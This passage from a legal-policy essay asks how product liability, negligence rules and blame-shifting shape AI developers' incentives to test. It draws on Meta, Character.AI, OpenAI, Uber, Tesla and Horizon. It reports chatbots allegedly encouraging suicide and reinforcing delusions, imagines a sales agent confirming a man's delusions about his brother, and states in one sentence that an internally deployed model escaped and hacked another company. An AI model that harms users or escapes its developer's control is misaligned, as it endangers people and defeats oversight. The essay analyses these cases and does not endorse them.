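The closest case to AI development involves Meta, which builds advanced AI models and employs researchers to study how Instagram and Facebook affect people. The District of Columbia sued the company in 2023 under its consumer protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four internal documents and then demanded them back, claiming privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams refused to order their return in October 2025.

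The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four documents containing messages between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023. Meta was already facing a large group of federal lawsuits over social media's effects on teenagers. In two of the documents, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth was about legal advice on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

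Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege doesn't protect advice that a client seeks to commit a crime, a fraud or similarly serious misconduct. This required only probable cause, meaning that a reasonable person could believe Meta had sought such advice. Williams explicitly did not decide whether Meta had acted on it. Meta describes its exchanges with its lawyers as "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

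Other rulings have gone both ways. In January 2026, Williams declined to reconsider the order (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). The same month, a federal judge in California found that the exception didn't apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). Meta lost again in Washington in July (MLex, 2026, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*), but that decision didn't fully endorse Williams's reasoning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Meta, says the court found no "clear and indisputable error", which is hard for a company to prove.

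The researchers' messages matter more here than the privilege dispute, and Meta didn't challenge their accuracy. According to the messages, lawyers gave liability as a reason to change or stop research. Even if the advice was lawful, this is evidence of a motive that Wagner's statistics couldn't show. However, the messages are researchers' accounts of what lawyers told them, and they date from after the federal lawsuits began. They also don't show how much research Meta would have done if nobody could sue it.

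Meta and other companies had also done enough research to give their lawyers cause for concern. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* describes a hearing at which plaintiffs' lawyers presented internal documents from Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. Meta's documents said that beauty filters can worsen body dissatisfaction, and Snap's linked a feature that counts consecutive days of messaging to compulsive use. The risk of liability hadn't stopped these companies from writing down such concerns, but seeing the documents in court may make other companies more cautious. Wagner expected the same reaction among manufacturers after courts punished companies that had hidden bad results.

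### Where disclosure and lawsuits helped

Some hospitals have tried telling patients about medical errors, and it doesn't seem to have increased their liability. The University of Michigan's health system began a programme in 2001 that combined disclosure with offers of compensation when the hospital was at fault. In a 2010 study, Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the change. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study period, so the programme may explain only part of the drop.

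Kachalia and colleagues later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had similar programmes with hospitals that had none. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal costs, and none had worse trends. This is good evidence that admitting a mistake doesn't have to lead to more lawsuits.

But a hospital usually discloses an error to one patient, who may already suspect something went wrong, and it can apologise and offer money in the same conversation. An AI developer that publishes a worrying test result informs everyone the system might have harmed, including people who would never have thought of suing. The hospital studies are therefore better evidence about how to respond to a known accident than about whether a developer can expect to benefit from looking for unknown risks.

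Lawsuits can also create useful safety data. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give the example of the Closed Claims Project, which pooled records of medical malpractice claims and used them to develop better practices. They say this helped to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance more widely available. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, and the report argues for more of it, but the example is still relevant because malpractice claims produced information that no single hospital would have had.

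Car recalls are another example. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawyers directly help start recalls by investigating defects. Reynolds argues that rules requiring plaintiffs to examine a car's design encourage these investigations, because plaintiffs usually have to hire an engineer or another expert.

Reynolds's finding is compatible with Wagner's argument, because liability could make a manufacturer investigate less while making its opponents investigate more. The public might still learn more overall. Whether this would work as well for AI depends on what outsiders can examine. A plaintiff's engineer can buy the same car and take it apart. An outside expert can often test an AI model, but usually can't see the training records or other users' conversations without a court order. The developer may also have changed or withdrawn the version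 that caused the harm.

### Separating liability from reputation and competition

Most of this evidence doesn't separate fear of lawsuits from fear of bad publicity. Schwarcz and colleagues note that state laws require companies to disclose only limited information about a cyberattack, so keeping a report out of court can also keep it out of the news. The change after the Capital One ruling suggests that lawyers respond to the risk of discovery, but it can't show whether their clients mainly feared damages or bad publicity.

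Ramakrishnan thinks market pressure explains much of companies' reluctance to investigate, and that liability makes it stronger. Some research Ramakrishnan cites suggests that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. If so, abolishing punitive damages would do little to encourage testing as long as lawyers could still find and publicise a bad result.

Liability may also have less influence on companies than either side assumes. Wagner cites a 1988 survey of 250 companies, in which only 19% had improved product safety in anticipation of liability and only 13% had redesigned any products. Wagner notes that this could mean companies pay little attention to liability, or that they have found reliable ways to avoid it.

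Competition can reduce testing even when nobody is worried about creating evidence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot encouraged his suicide. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could release GPT-4o a day before a Google launch. If that is true, changing the liability rules would help only if the expected damages outweighed the advantage of releasing first.

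OpenAI replied that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also cited its published safety scorecard. This is a small piece of evidence against the theory, because at least one AI developer is using its tests as a defence. But one would expect a developer with good results to cite them, so the reply doesn't show what OpenAI would do if it expected bad ones.

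Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers may have more reason to avoid testing than other manufacturers, because no regulator has comparable powers to investigate them. Agencies can demand information or tests from carmakers and chemical companies, for example. This difference is shrinking, as Ramakrishnan also notes, because California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to adopt protocols against some catastrophic risks.

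AI developers also have a commercial reason for testing, which chemical companies mostly lacked. For example, customers want to know how well a model writes software, and testing this may also reveal that the model can find security flaws for an attacker. Liability is more likely to discourage tests that don't help sell the product, such as a long study of whether a companion chatbot makes lonely users worse off.

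## What follows when the harm is treated as a product defect?

Whether a developer gains or loses by testing depends partly on what an injured person has to prove. In a product liability case, that person has to prove the product was defective, and American courts use several standards to decide whether it was. A developer may win under one standard with a test report that would be useless under another.

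### Ways to prove a defect

Catherine Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts changed their approach as products changed. In 1965 the Second Restatement endorsed strict liability for products more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most cases then involved a single faulty item, such as a bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. Plaintiffs later began to challenge whole designs, and courts responded by weighing a design's risks against its benefits, a test much closer to negligence.

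Under this risk-utility test, jurors compare a design with safer ones. The Third Restatement of 1998 goes further and requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Courts haven't widely adopted that requirement, but most use some form of risk-utility test. In the earlier example, a flaw in a heating system lets pipes burst and does $50 million of damage. Suppose an engineer had written a memo before the accident proposing a minimum temperature that the AI couldn't override. The memo would give the building owners an alternative design and evidence that it was feasible at the time. If the engineer had estimated the cost at $20 million, the memo would help the owners, while an estimate of $80 million would help the developer. The engineer can't know the figure before doing the work, so a lawyer worried about liability may prefer that nobody writes the memo.

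California's rule makes such records more useful to developers. Ramakrishnan quotes the state's standard jury instruction, under which the owners must prove that the developer sold the product, that they were harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The developer then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which would be hard if it had never measured those risks.

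California plaintiffs can instead use the consumer-expectations test, which descends from the 1965 rule. Jurors ask whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The building owners could argue that nobody expects a heating system to freeze the pipes, and the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. Good test results are therefore a weak defence, although running the tests might have prevented the accident. Advertisements and published safety claims matter more, because they affect what customers expect. In practice the test may not be very strict. Ramakrishnan cites James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who found that courts supporting the test mostly rely on cases in which the accident itself suggested carelessness.

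In a failure-to-warn case, courts ask whether the developer gave reasonable warnings about risks it knew of or should have known of. Test results show the developer what to warn about, and a warning usually costs less than a redesign. The results are also evidence of when the developer learned of the risk. A developer that avoids testing may still be liable, because courts have required makers of drugs and medical devices to test adequately. The duty to warn can also continue after the sale if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk. Sharkey concludes that AI developers can't simply test a model before release, document the results and ignore what happens next. Complaints and usage logs are then evidence of when a developer should have issued a warning.

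The malfunction doctrine, in section 3 of the Third Restatement, lets the owners prove a defect without the developer's documents if they show that the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and wasn't caused solely by something else. If pipes froze in an occupied building with a working boiler and sensible settings, a jury could infer a defect. A developer gains little under this rule by avoiding a written report, but it does gain from keeping detailed operating logs, which might show that a caretaker had switched the system off. The requirement that the defect existed when the developer sold the product fits AI awkwardly, because a developer may change a model many times while customers are using it.

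### Whether a chatbot is a product

These tests apply only if the AI system is a product. The best-known ruling on whether it is one is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mostly ones playing characters from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he asked one of them what it would say if he came home to it right now. It urged him to, and moments later he shot himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

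The defendants argued that the app was a service rather than a product. Judge Anne Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, but she ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and also about the app's design. It didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent content, she said. In Conway's view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

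This ruling gives developers a clear reason to test their age checks, filters and reporting tools. It is less clear what would happen if an app with an excellent age check told an adult to hurt himself. The distinction between an app's design and what it writes is also hard to apply to a chatbot. A character's stutter is both a design choice and part of what the character writes, and developers shape all of a model's answers by training it.

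The case also shows how a company's caution can help a plaintiff. Conway found that the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care because they allegedly knew about the risks. She cited, among other passages, one about Google employees who had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Conway also let Garcia's claim about warnings continue. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known how dangerous it was. Under Florida law, however, people who didn't read a warning can't blame their injury on its wording, so a clear warning to parents could have helped the company.

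Conway was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so she took Garcia's allegations as true. She also said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might protect. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The parties settled before the court reached the merits. Lawyers disagree about whether Conway decided that the chatbot is a product. Ramakrishnan reads the order as holding that it is, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as open.

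Later rulings haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The combined proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), but the name is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. That suit includes strict liability and negligence claims, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports, but the judge was deciding only whether to wait for a similar state case.

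Social media cases are the closest precedents, and they conflict. In 2023 a federal court in California allowed product claims about particular features of social media platforms, while a state court there ruled that the platforms weren't products but let negligence claims continue. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive features, even though the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. This is only one verdict, but it suggests that plaintiffs can win even if they fail to persuade the court that the technology is a product.

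*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes new suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026. OpenAI is also fighting a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The case shows a limit of warnings, because a notice on a gunman's screen wouldn't protect the people he meant to shoot.

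The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law on principles taken from products liability. Such a law could spare plaintiffs from having to argue that a model is a product. Its effect on developers' testing would still depend on which standard courts used to identify a defect and who had to prove what.

### Test records in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In its suit against OpenAI, Adam Raine's family argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That theory doesn't require evidence of how OpenAI tested the model. But the family also alleges that OpenAI rushed its evaluation and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.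 These allegations support a negligence claim, and they may also lead a jury to award more in damages.

A similar complaint, over the death of Soelberg's mother, also accuses Microsoft of approving the model's release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, knowing that the testing had been cut short. If claims like this succeed, companies may become less willing to review a partner's safety tests, or may refuse to approve a release until the tests are complete.

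The published safety scorecard that OpenAI cites in its defence could help it meet its burden of proof under California's risk-utility test. But the scorecard might also help the family, because a published passing result gives parents a reason to expect a safe product. Its value as a defence depends on what OpenAI measured, since a test of single answers, for example, would reveal little about conversations that continue for months.

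Test scores may not settle causation either. OpenAI says Raine already had a mental illness, so the parties may dispute whether the chatbot caused his death even if they agree about its flaws. The record of his conversations is probably more useful than the test scores for answering that question. When Mondaq described the case in 2026, the court hadn't resolved duty, defect or causation.

Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. That defence gives companies an incentive to test, because they need evidence of their precautions to show the jury. The incentive is strongest for well-known risks such as suicide, where a company without any tests would look careless, and weaker for risks that nobody outside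 the company has thought of.

### What product law misses

Products liability applies when someone sells or distributes a product, so it doesn't cover many of the ways a model can do harm. Ramakrishnan imagines three cases in which the developer has done neither. In the first, a thief steals a model that the developer guarded badly. In the second, a foreign adversary intercepts a model on its way to a government laboratory for testing. In the third, a developer uses a model internally as a sales agent, and the agent meets a man on a message board and confirms his delusions about his brother, whom the man then attacks. Publishing a model's weights without a commercial motive almost certainly falls outside product law too.

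Negligence law covers all of these, although courts sometimes decide on policy grounds that a defendant owed no duty. Product law's gap for internal use is especially important because at least one internally deployed model has already escaped and hacked into another company. If product law replaced negligence instead of adding to it, a developer could reduce its liability by keeping a dangerous model for its own use, where outsiders would know least about it.

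Courts could broaden the definition of distribution, but this might hold the wrong people responsible, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. A hobbyist who downloads a free model and builds it into a small app might be liable for a flaw that only the original developer could have found.

Product law also focuses jurors on the finished product. Suppose a model has a hidden tendency that proper testing would have revealed. Jurors in a negligence case would ask how much testing a careful company would have done. In a design-defect case, they would look for an alternative design, even though much of the model's behaviour comes from automated training rather than a blueprint. Product law fits even worse when the failure was human, such as an employee ignoring signs that a customer was planning a cyberattack, because the model itself may not have been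 defective.

Sharkey considers the focus on products an advantage, because a developer's practices are often opaque. She has also pointed out, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, that plaintiffs can cite choices about training data and testing in a products claim. He replies that the legal frame can distort how much those choices matter. This is plausible, but he infers it from the wording of jury instructions, not from studies of jurors. Plaintiffs can often claim negligence as well, though that doesn't always help. In 1998 a California appeals court held that General Motors couldn't have been negligent in designing a car if the design wasn't defective.

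Because the focus is on the finished product, records of how carefully a company tested matter less. This has opposing effects on a developer's incentives, since a bad test report does less damage and a good one offers less protection.

Sharkey still expects products liability to reveal information. She gives the example of prescription drugs, where lawsuits uncover side effects that clinical trials missed, and regulators can then demand new warnings. But regulators require those trials before a drug goes on sale. Like the chemical figures discussed earlier, the example supports combining lawsuits with compulsory testing more than relying on lawsuits alone. Sharkey also favours combining them.

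Another objection is that a test based on what users expect may not protect other people. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer by people injured when someone turned its product into a bomb. One reason was that the plaintiffs couldn't show the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, an AI model that helps a customer attack a power station has worked as that customer expected. A developer worried mainly about this test would have more reason to look for dangers to its users than to anyone else.

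### A malfunction rule for negligence cases

Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule for negligence cases would apply even when a developer hasn't sold anything. He suggests defining a malfunction either as conduct that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or as conduct that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would qualify under either definition. The victim would still have to prove that the behaviour caused the injury.

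In the weaker form of the rule, the malfunction is enough to get the case to a jury, which may but need not infer that the developer was careless. In the stronger form, the developer loses unless it proves that it probably wasn't careless. Courts already allow a similar inference in ordinary negligence cases, under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur. One version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, a test that doesn't separate careful AI developers from careless ones. Another requires that such accidents ordinarily result from negligence, and Ramakrishnan's proposal would make that requirement more specific for AI.

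He also favors the rule because it would make suing easier by not requiring an expert witness. Victims may struggle to find one, because many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study new models.

The rule could also change the value of keeping test records. Suppose a malfunction has done $10 million of damage, and that when the developer decided whether to keep records, it had a 70% chance of good test results and a 30% chance of bad ones. The table uses invented percentages for how often the victim wins.

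| Rule | No records | Good results | Bad results | Expected payment without records | Expected payment with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 20% | 10% | 80% | $2.0 million | $3.1 million |
| Jury may infer carelessness | 60% | 20% | 90% | $6.0 million | $4.1 million |
| Developer must disprove carelessness | 90% | 30% | 100% | $9.0 million | $5.1 million |

Under ordinary negligence, keeping records costs the developer $1.1 million, because the victim can rarely prove anything without them. Records are worth $1.9 million to the developer under the weaker malfunction rule and $3.9 million under the stronger one. Before choosing to keep records, a developer would need to be at least 86% confident of good results under ordinary negligence, compared with 43% under the weaker rule and 14% under the stronger one.

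These figures leave out the accidents that a developer could prevent by acting on bad results. Including them would make testing more attractive, though including punitive damages for known risks, which are also left out, would make it less attractive. A developer that needs good results in its files might also choose easy tests, so the rule would work well only if jurors could tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

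The inference of carelessness also becomes weaker as the number of users grows. If a chatbot holds a billion conversations a year and encourages self-harm in one out of ten million, it will do so about 100 times a year. Each transcript would look terrible to a jury, but the jury couldn't tell from it how rare the failure was. Under the stronger rule, the developer would have to measure that rate and defend it. This is a good reason to prefer the stronger rule, provided jurors will accept that a careful company's product can sometimes do something dreadful.

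### Can a strict rule penalise safety measures?

The rule on manufacturing defects makes a developer strictly liable when its product departs from the intended design. An airbag's intended design lists the physical conditions under which it should inflate, so an airbag that follows the list hasn't departed from its design, even if a passenger is hurt. An AI developer's safety filter may be defined only by a goal, such as blocking replies that encourage self-harm. On one reading of the rule, every harmful reply that gets through departs from the intended design. The developer would then be strictly liable for each failure of its filter, while a competitor with no filter would face only the claim that its design was unreasonable, which is harder to prove.

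Some invented numbers show when this would matter. Suppose a chatbot without a filter causes 100 injuries a year, each costing $1 million, and 30% of the victims can prove that the design was defective. The developer expects to pay $30 million a year. A filter that prevents 60 of the injuries would leave 40, and the developer would pay $40 million if it were strictly liable for all of them. Even if the filter were free to install, it would raise the developer's annual payments by $10 million. A filter that prevents 90 injuries would reduce them to $10 million.

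In this example, the developer gains from a free filter only if it prevents more than 70% of the injuries. The threshold depends on how often victims win when there is no filter. Once competitors have working filters, a victim can point to them as a reasonable alternative design. If 80% of victims could win with that argument, a filter would only have to prevent more than 20% of injuries to be worth installing. The rule would therefore mostly discourage imperfect safety measures that are not yet standard.

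That would be a serious drawback, but courts may never read the rule this way. Ramakrishnan notes that a manufacturing defect is generally a flaw in a particular item, not the entire product line. If every copy of a filter misses the same kind of message, the flaw is in the design, and victims must meet one of the other tests. The argument is a good reason for courts to keep that distinction. Otherwise, developers would also have a reason to write modest safety goals, because a model that encouraged self-harm would be defective if its developer had promised in a memo that it never would.

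One proposal is to define a defect by the product's performance instead of its maker's intentions. A product would be defective if it was more dangerous than consumers would expect after reading an adequate warning. Suppose a developer accurately tells customers that its filter stops about 90% of dangerous replies. A reply that gets through isn't automatically a defect, but if the filter actually stops only 70%, the victims have a strong case. The developer would need to measure the rate before advertising it, so this definition could reward both testing and disclosure.

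The reward depends on how specific the warning has to be. If courts accepted a notice that the chatbot "may make mistakes", a developer could lower users' expectations without testing anything. Honest figures wouldn't help people injured by the 10% of dangerous replies that the filter misses, who might get no compensation unless they could prove that a better filter was feasible. The approach also works poorly for bystanders, who never read the warning or agreed to the risk. For them, courts would have to ask what safety the public can fairly expect, which is close to the second definition of a malfunction in Ramakrishnan's negligence rule.

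## What follows when the harm is blamed on the user?

A developer accused of selling a defective AI system often replies that the system worked and the user made the mistake. If a court agrees, the developer pays little or nothing, so it has less incentive to provide clearer alerts or better logs. Blaming users can be fair and can make them more careful, but it reduces accidents mainly when users could have prevented the harm.

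### How blame reaches the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which people blamed a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The title refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on bad information, and managers had kept the reactor running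 for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 involved a badly designed alert. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning resumed. All 228 people on board died. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

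Certification rules can make blaming the user almost automatic. Under American standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane then crashes, only the pilot can be said to have failed. But people are bad at taking over suddenly, because their attention drifts and their skills fade when a machine does most of the work.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea about public perceptions, so they can't show how often operators take unfair blame or how courts would divide liability. Elish also gives a counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians' only sign that something was wrong was that patients felt pain, and investigators had already spent months looking for the cause when the story broke. People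 seem quicker to blame operators when the machine did what its designers intended and a person visibly did something wrong.

Air travel also became much safer while pilots continued to take the blame for crashes. One likely reason is that investigators examine the flight recorders no matter who seems to be at fault, so a manufacturer can't count on blaming the pilot to end the inquiry.

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame. Participants read hypothetical cases in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was driving and the other could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

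Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards faulty software, and suggest that legislators set the safety standards instead. The participants didn't have to decide on damages, and they were told who had made an error, which is often the main dispute in a trial. Still, the result suggests that a developer with faulty software gains a lot by showing that the user also made a mistake, which is often easy to do.

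A developer can also design a product so that the user is likely to share the blame. In 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal. This improves safety if drivers look before they approve, but it makes them seem responsible even if they don't. The box the host ticked in the party-supplies example has a similar effect.

### The safety driver in Tempe

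In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Video showed her looking down just before the crash, and police concluded she had been streaming a television show. Within days, as Elish recounts, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and charges against the driver were possible.

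The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gave a fuller account in its 2019 final report. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and cut the staff in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown whether drivers were paying attention. The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor.

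In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

It was reasonable to hold Vasquez partly responsible, since the board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But Uber had much easier ways to prevent the accident than relying on someone to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. After the crash, it put a second person back in its test cars and monitored its drivers more closely. By then it had stopped its road tests for months and settled with Herzberg's family. Publicity and the risk of losing permission to test may therefore have given Uber the incentive that criminal law didn't.

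### A split verdict against Tesla

Civil courts can divide responsibility between a driver and a company. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

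Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury sided with the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This time the victims were bystanders, who had neither chosen to rely on Autopilot nor ignored its warnings.

The plaintiffs argued that the car's design was defective under the tests described in the previous section. They said Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for, checked their attention through their hands on the wheel rather than with a camera, and built automatic brakes that responded only to obstacles in the car's lane. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019, and that McGee was solely to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator,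 which overrode the cruise control.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

A carmaker's incentive to prevent harm depends on how much of the compensation it has to pay. Suppose a camera that tracks drivers' eyes would prevent $100 million of harm a year. If juries always blamed the driver, the carmaker would save nothing in damages by installing it. If juries made the carmaker pay 33% of the compensation, it would save $33 million, so it would install a system that cost $20 million. It wouldn't install one that cost $40 million, even though the benefit to society would be much larger than the cost.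 Punitive damages could make up the difference, but they are hard to predict.

Tesla also argues that such verdicts will deter innovation and lead manufacturers to abandon safety features, because any feature may embolden a few reckless drivers. This is a reasonable concern about features that help most drivers. But two of the three alleged defects were that Autopilot lacked limits on where people could use it and on how inattentive they could be while using it. A carmaker could reduce its liability by adding those limits, without removing any safety features.

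The verdict may still be thrown out. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, along with a brief in which business groups ask the court to reject the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want it thrown out, or at least want punitive damages capped at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that cap would be about $128 million.

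Tesla has settled other cases before trial. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports a confidential settlement over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the car's driver. The judge had allowed a claim that Tesla misled customers about Autopilot, and considered the name misleading. That kind of claim makes it harder to blame a driver for trusting the car too much. But because the case was settled, no jury will examine the evidence in public.

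### The missing crash data

To decide how much of a crash was the driver's fault, a jury needs to know what the car detected and did. In the Key Largo case, that information was in a file called a collision snapshot. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla right after the crash, received confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion.

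The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla handed over some video and logs but maintained it had never received the complete snapshot, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. A hacker working for them found the snapshot within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

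The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. Testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team suggested that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, and Bloom found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional. The episode therefore can't prove that Tesla withheld data to avoid liability.

Both sides used the recovered data at trial, which showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. The plaintiffs said this proved that Autopilot should have warned McGee, and Tesla's lawyer that an attentive driver would have had time to react. A company has a reason to keep its logs because it can't always predict which side they will help. But if it expects to win by blaming the driver, it has less reason to search hard for a record of how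 its own system performed.

Bloom ordered Tesla to repay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data. That is a small penalty compared with what damaging evidence could cost a company, so it would be a weak deterrent on its own. The jury may have imposed a much larger penalty, since a person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Tesla now argues that jurors should never have heard about the dispute. If the appeals court agrees, carmakers will have less to fear from losing or overlooking crash data.

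In a separate crash lawsuit, a judge sanctioned Tesla after finding that it had failed to produce thousands of pages of reports it possessed, according to Electrek. Outsiders may also find it harder to recover data themselves. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he couldn't extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

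The British Post Office accused users of crimes, not just mistakes. From 1999 it used accounting software called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters responsible for these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. By 2015 British courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office.

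A rule of evidence made these cases easier for prosecutors to win. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster could see only what was on the branch's own terminal, while Fujitsu and the Post Office had the records of known bugs. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010. She was convicted of stealing about £74,000 and went to prison while pregnant.

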